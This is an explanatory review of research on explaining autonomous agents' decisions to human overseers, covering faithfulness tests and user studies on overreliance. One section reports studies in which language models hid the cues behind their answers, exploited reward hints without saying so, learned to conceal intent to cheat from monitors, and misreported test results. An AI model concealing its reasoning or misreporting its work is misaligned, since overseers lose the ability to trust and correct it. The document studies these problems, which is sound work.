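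This example shows what a controller could learn from a decomposition. Suppose the direct route has a 10 percent chance of entering the zone, while a detour is safe but ends three miles off target. The direct route has an expected safety score of −20 and an expected arrival score of 180, since the aircraft arrives 90 percent of the time. The detour scores 0 and 170, so it gains 20 points on safety, loses 10 on arrival and wins by 10. The two routes would tie if the detour ended four miles off target. A controller might well think that a 10 percent chance of entering a no-fly zone should count for more than missing the target by four miles.

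Mehmeti and colleagues plan to add reward decomposition, but they first tried a *saliency map*, which measures how much the agent's highest score would change if each input changed slightly. Near the no-fly zone, the score was most sensitive to the zone's coordinates, and towards the end of the flight, it was most sensitive to the target. This could reassure a controller that the agent is responding to the right things, but it doesn't explain why the agent turned left rather than right.

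Another problem with this map is that the zone is always in the same place in the study's set-up, so the agent never had a chance to learn what a different position would mean. A controller may therefore learn very little from the agent's sensitivity to those coordinates. No controllers took part in the study.

### Showing how the agent behaves

An overseer who has watched an agent in a few well-chosen situations may need fewer explanations of single decisions. A *behaviour summary* is a set of short recordings that shows a person how an agent tends to act. Choosing the recordings is difficult. A robotaxi, for example, spends much of its time on uneventful roads, so a random selection would mostly show routine driving.

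Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, studied summaries for a person who can take over from a simulated car on a motorway. Their software collects many recordings of the car and scores different sets of five. To score a set, it trains a simple model to imitate the car from those five recordings alone, then measures how well the model predicts the car's actions in other situations. There are too many sets to test them all, so the software starts with random ones, combines recordings from the best and repeats.

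The researchers gave the car a deliberate fault. It drove well in three of the four lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or only braked. They showed each of 160 participants a summary with either a high or a low score. Participants then saw ten pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. In five pairs, the car was about to drive badly in one scene. People who had seen the high-scoring summary chose correctly more often, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

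Knowing the pattern could prevent many needless takeovers. Suppose each takeover deducts 2 points, and prevents a loss of 10 if the car is in the left lane but nothing otherwise. Over 100 occasions, 25 of them in the left lane, a person who always takes over loses 200 points to prevent a loss of 250. A person who knows the pattern can take over only in the left lane, losing 50 points to prevent the same loss.

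The experiment doesn't show that people would get this benefit on the road. Participants had to take over in exactly one scene of each pair, so they couldn't intervene too often or too rarely. A fault confined to one lane is also unusually easy to describe, and real faults may depend on several conditions at once.

Summaries can mislead people too. In a pilot study, participants who saw a crash in the summary tended to associate the agent with crashes, regardless of its speed or how it changed lanes. A recording of a rare accident may be the most important one to show, but people may conclude from it that the agent crashes often. Stating how many such accidents occurred, and over how many hours of driving, would probably help.

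### Teaching an idea the person lacks

A commander already knows what rubble is, and a controller knows what fuel is, but sometimes a person lacks the idea behind an agent's decision. The commentators seem to have lacked it at move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, and teach them to some of the world's best players.

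AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Before choosing a move, the program also searches through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected. They looked for a set of weights $v$ that gives the preferred continuation a score at least as high at every step:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z^{+}_{t} \geq v \cdot z^{-}_{t} \ \text{ for all } t \leq T$$

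Here $z^{+}_{t}$ is the network's list of numbers after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation, $z^{-}_{t}$ is the list for a rejected continuation, and $T$ is the number of moves compared. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the total size of the weights, favours solutions in which most weights are zero. The researchers treat each solution as a candidate concept. The concept has no name, but they can find other positions in which the same weights separate the preferred continuation from the rejected one.

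The researchers first tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some example positions and kept the concept only if this helped it with others. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters and removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, which did not seem specific to AlphaZero. This left fewer than two in 100 of the original candidates.

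Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, they solved new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
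|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn move from Black, and only then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, which lets White give up the queen several moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's moves in none of the first four puzzles on this concept and in two of the four afterwards.

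Schut and colleagues fairly call the study a proof of concept. A split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11 percent of the time by chance, although they report that the average gain per concept was statistically significant. The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to look for strange moves when a puzzle comes from AlphaZero. The researchers acknowledge this but think it less likely with players who search for unusual ideas anyway. They could have tested it by showing other grandmasters the same number of AlphaZero's continuations from unrelated positions, as they did with the weaker version of the program.

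An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a concept that one grandmaster apparently failed to learn, which was to take control of more of the board instead of winning back lost material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the teaching but rejected it in a later puzzle. The paper also mentions that grandmasters often wrote down AlphaZero's move as a possibility and then played something else. Their scores may therefore understate their understanding, or they may have understood the idea without trusting it.

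Teaching by example avoids having to explain a new idea in existing terms, but it takes skilled people and a lot of their time. It also needs a teacher that is nearly always right. AlphaZero is far stronger than any human, so its moves are good examples to learn from. Rescue work and air traffic control have no equally good source of examples, and controllers who trained on an agent's unusual plans might learn its mistakes as well.

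### How much to say, and when

A detailed explanation can be accurate and still fail because the listener has no attention to spare. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, treat this as a trade between two quantities. Let $X$ be the features of a situation, $Y$ the reward the agent gives it, and $Z$ the simplified description that the person receives. The best description maximises

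$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

The first term measures how much the description reveals about the reward, in bits, and the second measures the description's complexity. A higher $\beta$ (beta) penalises complexity more, so the method puts more situations with similar rewards into the same group.

Suppose the search robot has given each of 16 rooms a different danger score from 1 to 16. Reporting every score exactly takes four bits per room. If the robot sorts the rooms by danger into four equal groups and reports each group's average, the description takes two bits per room, and the commander's estimate of a room's danger is off by one point on average. With two groups, it takes one bit per room, and the average error doubles to two points. Two groups may be enough for deciding where to send firefighters first, but too coarse for choosing between two similar rooms.

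Sanneman and colleagues tested the idea with people in two simulated tasks. Participants reported higher workload with more complex descriptions and understood the agent's reward less well with less accurate ones. Accuracy was related to their understanding of the agent's policy in only one of the tasks. The other task used more complicated pictures, so well-chosen content may not help if the display is hard to read. These results support the general trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, but they don't establish how long an explanation should be for someone in the middle of an emergency.

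An agent can save the user's attention by explaining its decisions only on request. Kong and colleagues describe interfaces that show the ordinary controls and supply explanations when the user asks. This suits a commander who has time and knows what to ask. But a commander who thinks the robot is making a dangerous mistake may stop it before asking for an explanation.

The robot could therefore speak up when it expects to surprise someone. It can use model reconciliation to predict this, because a plan is likely to look wrong if it is much worse in the person's model than the plan they would expect. The nine-minute route looks five minutes too long to the person, so the robot should mention the rubble as it turns away from the corridor. If the difference were ten seconds, it could probably keep quiet, since interrupting also takes time. If a message takes ten seconds to read and a needless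 takeover wastes two minutes, sending the message saves time overall only if more than one in 12 messages prevents a needless takeover.

Sometimes there is no time for any message. When Auto GCAS takes control of a fighter jet, the pilot may be four seconds from the ground, so the pilot has to learn beforehand when the system will act, and can study a recording afterwards. Menkes and colleagues similarly doubt that a person in a car could absorb an explanation of each situation in real time and immediately decide whether to take over, so they show the summary before the drive begins. A person can learn from such a summary which lane to watch, but not about rubble that a robot has only just found, so the robot still needs to send a short message when it changes route.

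## Are the explanations true, and do they help?

Suppose the search robot turns west and messages the commander that it heard tapping in the west wing. The message is a *faithful explanation* only if the tapping caused the robot to turn. To use the message well, the commander has to leave the robot alone if the turn is sound and call it back if it isn't, which researchers call *appropriate reliance*.

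An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. A printout of every calculation in the robot's neural network would be faithful, but no commander could use it. The robot might also turn west out of a habit from training but say it turned because of tapping. If the tapping is real, this explanation rightly persuades the commander to let the robot continue. It does no harm this time, but the commander learns to trust a robot that would have turned west without any tapping.

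### Testing whether an explanation is true

Engineers can test the robot's message by replaying the decision with the tapping removed from the recording. If the robot still turns west, the tapping wasn't necessary. It may still have played a part, because a heat sensor could also have pointed west, and either signal could have been enough. The engineers should therefore try removing both. They can also change something the message leaves out, such as the order of the two wings in the robot's instructions. If the robot then goes east, the order mattered, and the message omitted a real cause.

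Researchers have used this method on the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of worked examples. In one version, they arranged the examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. The researchers reviewed 426 of these explanations and found one that mentioned the pattern.

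Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write much longer reasoning before they answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and selected the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did so in about 39 percent. The researchers also trained a model in six settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned reward. The model learned to exploit the hint in over 99 percent of cases, but in five of the six settings its reasoning mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

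An overseer can therefore learn little from the absence of a suspicious reason. Suppose an agent bases 10 of its 1,000 decisions on an improper cue, and the cue appears in its explanations for a quarter of those 10. Someone who reads all 1,000 explanations will find two or three of them. If no such cue appears in an explanation, the probability that the decision was based on one falls only from 1 percent to about 0.75 percent. The exact rates come from models that are now old, so anyone who relies on a newer model's reasoning needs to test that model.

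Models could also use these hints very easily without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the test in 2025 with hints that took work to decode, and found that models which used them almost always showed that work in their reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggle to hide a task from a monitor when they need written reasoning to do it. So a model's reasoning is better evidence about a long calculation than about a small influence on its answer. A search robot that compares six routes in writing has probably used the comparison, but its log could easily omit that it favoured whichever route came first.

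Training can make written reasoning less faithful. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model still cheated often, but learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning. A developer who rewards an agent for reassuring explanations could get the same result by accident.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that software agents can also misrepresent a tool's output or write reports that conceal failures. Such misreporting is easier to catch than a hidden motive because the ordinary code around the model can record what the tool returned. If the agent reports that all tests passed, the user can check the recorded test results.

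### What a planner can guarantee

Explanations computed from a planner's own model are better supported. When a commander asks why the robot didn't take the four-minute corridor, software can delete the rubble from the robot's map and run the planner again. If the planner now chooses the corridor, the rubble was the reason. Here the test produces the explanation, whereas with a language model researchers have to apply the same test after the explanation is given.

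This guarantee covers only the planner's model, so "rubble blocks the corridor" can be a faithful explanation of a bad decision if the rubble is really dust. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the planner ran out of time, since it may never have considered a better route, and comparing costs afterwards won't reveal that.

Explanations of learned policies may be only partly accurate. If an agent chooses by adding separate scores for safety and time, a list of those scores accurately shows the last step of its decision, but not where the scores came from. Other methods change a neural network's inputs and fit a simpler model to the results. The simpler model only approximates the network, so it can be wrong about any particular decision.

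### Explanations that persuade

Most experiments on whether explanations help people have not tested whether the explanations were true. In several, the researchers invented both the AI's answers and its reasons. This let them control when the AI was wrong, but the results concern how people react to explanations in general, rather than to faithful ones.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used real AI systems. People judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. Each condition had about 100 people. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which for the reviews meant highlighted words that supported the AI's answer.

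On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone 84 percent. Together they were right 89 percent of the time without explanations and 88 percent with them, an insignificant difference. The pairs beat both the person and the AI, which was unusual in the meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so people did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

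Book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were ones that people working alone rarely made, and participants learned after each answer whether they were right. Some of their comments suggest that a few obvious blunders may have taught them to discount the AI. An overseer who seldom gets such feedback would not have the chance to learn this way.

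The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both answers when the AI was less sure. This applied to 25 reviews in each set of 50, including seven of the eight the AI got wrong. People did agree with the AI less on these reviews, but doubting it is only useful to someone who can then find the right answer, and participants' accuracy didn't significantly improve.

In another condition, one of the researchers picked the highlighted phrases by hand. These explanations had nothing to do with how the AI had reached its answer, yet more people found them useful (on beer reviews, 53 percent, against 38 percent for the AI's own highlights). They didn't make people significantly more accurate either. People evidently liked a well-chosen reason whether or not it was the AI's.

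An explanation that merely persuades can look like a success. Suppose 90 of an agent's 100 decisions are sound. Without explanations, an overseer accepts 80 percent of the sound decisions and half of the unsound ones, and so judges 77 correctly. If explanations raise both rates by ten percentage points, the overseer judges 85 correctly but accepts six unsound decisions instead of five. The explanations prevent nine needless stops and add one error, which does more harm than good if an error is more than nine times as harmful as a needless stop. Researchers therefore have to report the two acceptance rates separately. The MAHALO trials with air traffic controllers measured agreement with advice, which can't show whether controllers agreed with the right advice.

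### Making people think first

One response is to make people think for themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to do this with 199 people online. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with one that had a similar flavour but less carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions and gave reasons for them, but it misidentified the main ingredient a quarter of the time.

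Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide before they saw it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The researchers call the last three designs *cognitive forcing*. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
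| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing people to think raised their success rate more than threefold when the AI was wrong, and cut the share who followed its wrong suggestion from 64 to 48 percent. But people with no AI still did far better on those questions. Some of those who had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion presumably picked the right ingredient and then switched to the wrong one.

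The forcing designs made no significant difference over all the questions. Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they probably did a little worse when it was right. The averages imply a fall from roughly 72 to 67 percent on those questions. The designs seem to have made people more sceptical in general as well as better at spotting errors. When someone is overseeing dangerous decisions, catching more errors may well justify that fall.

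The study offers mixed evidence for its best-known finding, that people dislike the designs that help them most. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but on average they rated them only slightly lower for trust and for wanting to use the system, and those differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues did find that people who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction could end up with the less safe one.

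People who enjoy demanding mental work also benefited more than those who don't on the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its replacement, although both groups got better at spotting the ingredient. Thinking first also takes time, and whether that matters depends on the task. A 30-second wait is harmless before a software agent deletes a database, but it would use up most of the 35 seconds that a collision-avoidance system gives a pilot.

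### Making errors easy to see

Another response is to make the agent's answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who accept a wrong answer have often made a choice, if not always a conscious one, that checking isn't worth the effort. In a simplified version of their account, let $p$ be the probability that the AI is wrong, $L$ the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and $c$ the cost of checking. If a check always finds the right answer, it is worthwhile when

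$$pL > c$$

On this account, an explanation helps only if it lowers $c$. This would explain many of the disappointing results. Reading a paragraph about why an answer to a logic question is right takes about as much effort as working out the answer, so a person who wasn't going to work it out won't read the paragraph either.

The researchers tested the account with 731 people and a set of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80 percent of the time. In some conditions it also drew its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

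In small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large mazes, which were 50 squares wide, it reduced such mistakes. Following a line to see whether it crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a large maze. A written version of the same path ("left, up, right, up"), which people had to trace square by square, did no better than no explanation.

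In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Under the formula, checking an AI that is wrong one time in five is worth up to 10 cents of effort at the higher payment and 0.2 cents at the lower one.

This is good evidence that the effort of checking matters, and the results are unusually consistent with one another. But a maze is a very favourable case, because everything needed to check the answer is on the screen and a path through a wall is indisputably wrong. Real agents often go wrong because of something the screen doesn't show. The blue line also required software that could recognise the error, and a robot with such software should fix its route before involving the commander.

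Under this formula, checking is harder to justify when an agent is very reliable. If $p$ falls from one in five to one in 1,000, checking has to take 1/200 of the effort to remain worthwhile, unless the stakes rise. The stakes are high in safety-critical work, but much of the loss falls on people other than the overseer, so an overseer who weighs only their own time and trouble will check too little.

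On this account, it is better for the search robot to show the commander a photograph of the rubble than to describe it in a sentence, because the commander can check the photograph in a couple of seconds.

### Doctors given dangerous advice

Intensive-care doctors have far more expertise than people recruited online, and their mistakes can kill patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 of these doctors prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients described on a computer. AI advice shifted the average fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour, or by 85 when it came with a list of the factors that most influenced the advice. How useful a doctor found the explanations did not predict how closely that doctor followed the advice. No one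 knows the best dose for these patients, so the experiment could not show whether the advice improved the prescriptions.

In a later experiment, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor chose doses for six patients, and a screen then showed an AI recommendation with four explanations. The researchers had made up both the recommendations and the explanations, and two of the six recommendations were plainly dangerous, with doses far too high or too low.

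The doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. Counting cases where they would ask a senior colleague for help, the figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92 percent. These figures are encouraging, though the researchers acknowledge that the extreme doses they used may have made the danger easier to spot. The 29 percent also matters because, if one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, only about one stop in 36 would be justified.

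The explanations probably don't deserve the credit. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where the doctors looked, using data from the 19 whose eye-tracking glasses worked. The AI screen drew an average of 962 looks when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra looks went to the recommendation itself. The explanations got 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small group.

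The doctors most likely recognised a dangerous dose because they knew what a reasonable one looked like. But every doctor saw the explanations, so we can't tell from the experiment how they would have done without them. A doctor could also get what they needed from an explanation in one glance. After the doctors had decided, the nurse tried to change their minds about one unsafe recommendation, with up to three scripted arguments. Two junior doctors who had stopped the recommendation then let it through.

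### Explaining work in progress

These experiments mostly concern one decision at a time. An agent that acts over many steps gives a person more to follow, and the person may have their own work to do.

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022, *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*) studied this in the video game Minecraft, where a person built a house while a robot teammate gathered materials and made parts. The robot followed a small decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions that led to an action. Depending on the condition, people saw no explanation, a short phrase about the robot's current decision, or the whole tree with the active branch highlighted. Both kinds of explanation were faithful, because the tree was the robot's actual policy.

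In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded games and answered questions about them. Both explanations helped them understand the robot's decisions, but only the tree helped them predict what it would do next. In the second, 30 people built the house with the robot. The 13 slower players finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but not with the tree. The 17 faster players took longer with explanations. People still thought the robot with the tree was more intelligent than the one without explanations.

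The explanations were true and improved understanding, but they still slowed some people down, apparently because reading them took attention away from building. The researchers split the players into "novices" and "experts" only after seeing how fast they built alone, which makes the contrast between the groups less certain. The robot was also designed to be a good teammate, so the experiment shows how explanations affect people when there is little to correct. Experts who were distracted by the explanations might still find them useful when the robot makes a mistake.

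*Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) tested a display that was sometimes wrong. Sixteen students and staff from a Dutch university supervised a simulated air traffic system that gave advice and carried it out after 30 seconds unless they objected. A diagram used a triangle for each neighbouring aircraft to show which speeds and headings would lead to a conflict with it. In some runs, one aircraft transmitted a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one, which moved its triangle and made some dangerous headings look safe.

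Half the participants could click on a triangle to highlight its aircraft, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle. In complex traffic, these participants were significantly better at working out which aircraft had the fault and what the fault was. The tool helped because the radar screen and the diagram used different sources of data, and participants could see that the two disagreed. A faithful explanation of the advice would have been that the heading was clear, which was true according to the faulty data but would not have revealed the disagreement.

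Better diagnosis did not lead people to reject significantly more of the faulty advice. Many participants accepted advice just to get manual control of the aircraft and then flew it their own way, although rejecting the advice would also have given them control. The participants weren't professional controllers, and each group had only eight people. Still, the result is a warning that pressing "accept" doesn't always mean agreeing.

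Each step a software agent takes adds to the work of checking it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the relevant details are also spread across components that can change or disappear, so there may be no practical way to answer a simple question such as why the agent changed its plan. Many users look at the plan instead, which is in effect an explanation given in advance. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people use a language-model agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights, and found that plausible plans could lead people to trust the agent when they shouldn't.

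It would be more practical to explain the few steps that nobody can undo. Before an agent deletes a database, for instance, the ordinary code around the agent could show the database's name, when anyone last used it, and whether a backup exists. The user can check these details in seconds, and they don't depend on what the agent says about itself.

### A trial of decisions that look wrong

The experiments suggest that an explanation is most likely to help when it makes an error much easier to see and the person has the time and knowledge to look. They leave open whether explaining a decision that looks wrong can get people to accept it when it is sound but not when it is unsound, which is the most important question for an agent that surprises people.

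To find out, researchers could collect decisions by a real agent, such as one that advises air traffic controllers, and keep only those to which experienced controllers object at first sight. A separate panel, with recordings and simulations of what would have followed, would sort them into sound and unsound. Other controllers would then judge the decisions, some with explanations and some without. The results might look like one of these invented cases:

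| | Sound decisions accepted | Unsound decisions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 40% | 40% |
| With explanations that help people tell them apart | 80% | 20% |
| With explanations that only persuade | 80% | 80% |
| With explanations that only raise doubts | 20% | 20% |

The researchers should first test whether the explanations are faithful by changing the factors they mention and rerunning the agent. One group could then get faithful explanations, and another could get equally fluent explanations that give a false reason. If both groups did equally well, any benefit would not come from what the explanations said. A third group could get only the evidence, such as the radar track, without the agent's reasoning. This might help just as much and would be much easier to provide.

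Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should judge explanations by what people do with them, not by ratings alone. The studies of doctors and meals support this view, because people's ratings did not match their behaviour. For agents that act over many steps, Gyevnar and Towers suggest testing whether people can identify the agent's current goal, since predicting one action out of hundreds reveals little. Researchers could also let an agent work towards an irreversible step and count how often people stop it in time.

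Such a trial is feasible. To detect a fall from 40 to 30 percent in how often controllers accept unsound decisions, researchers would need about 350 judgements of unsound decisions in each group. Eighteen controllers per group could provide these by judging 20 each, but the trial would need more people because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Controllers who know that many of the decisions are unsound will also be unusually suspicious, so explanations that pass this trial would need a second one on ordinary shifts.
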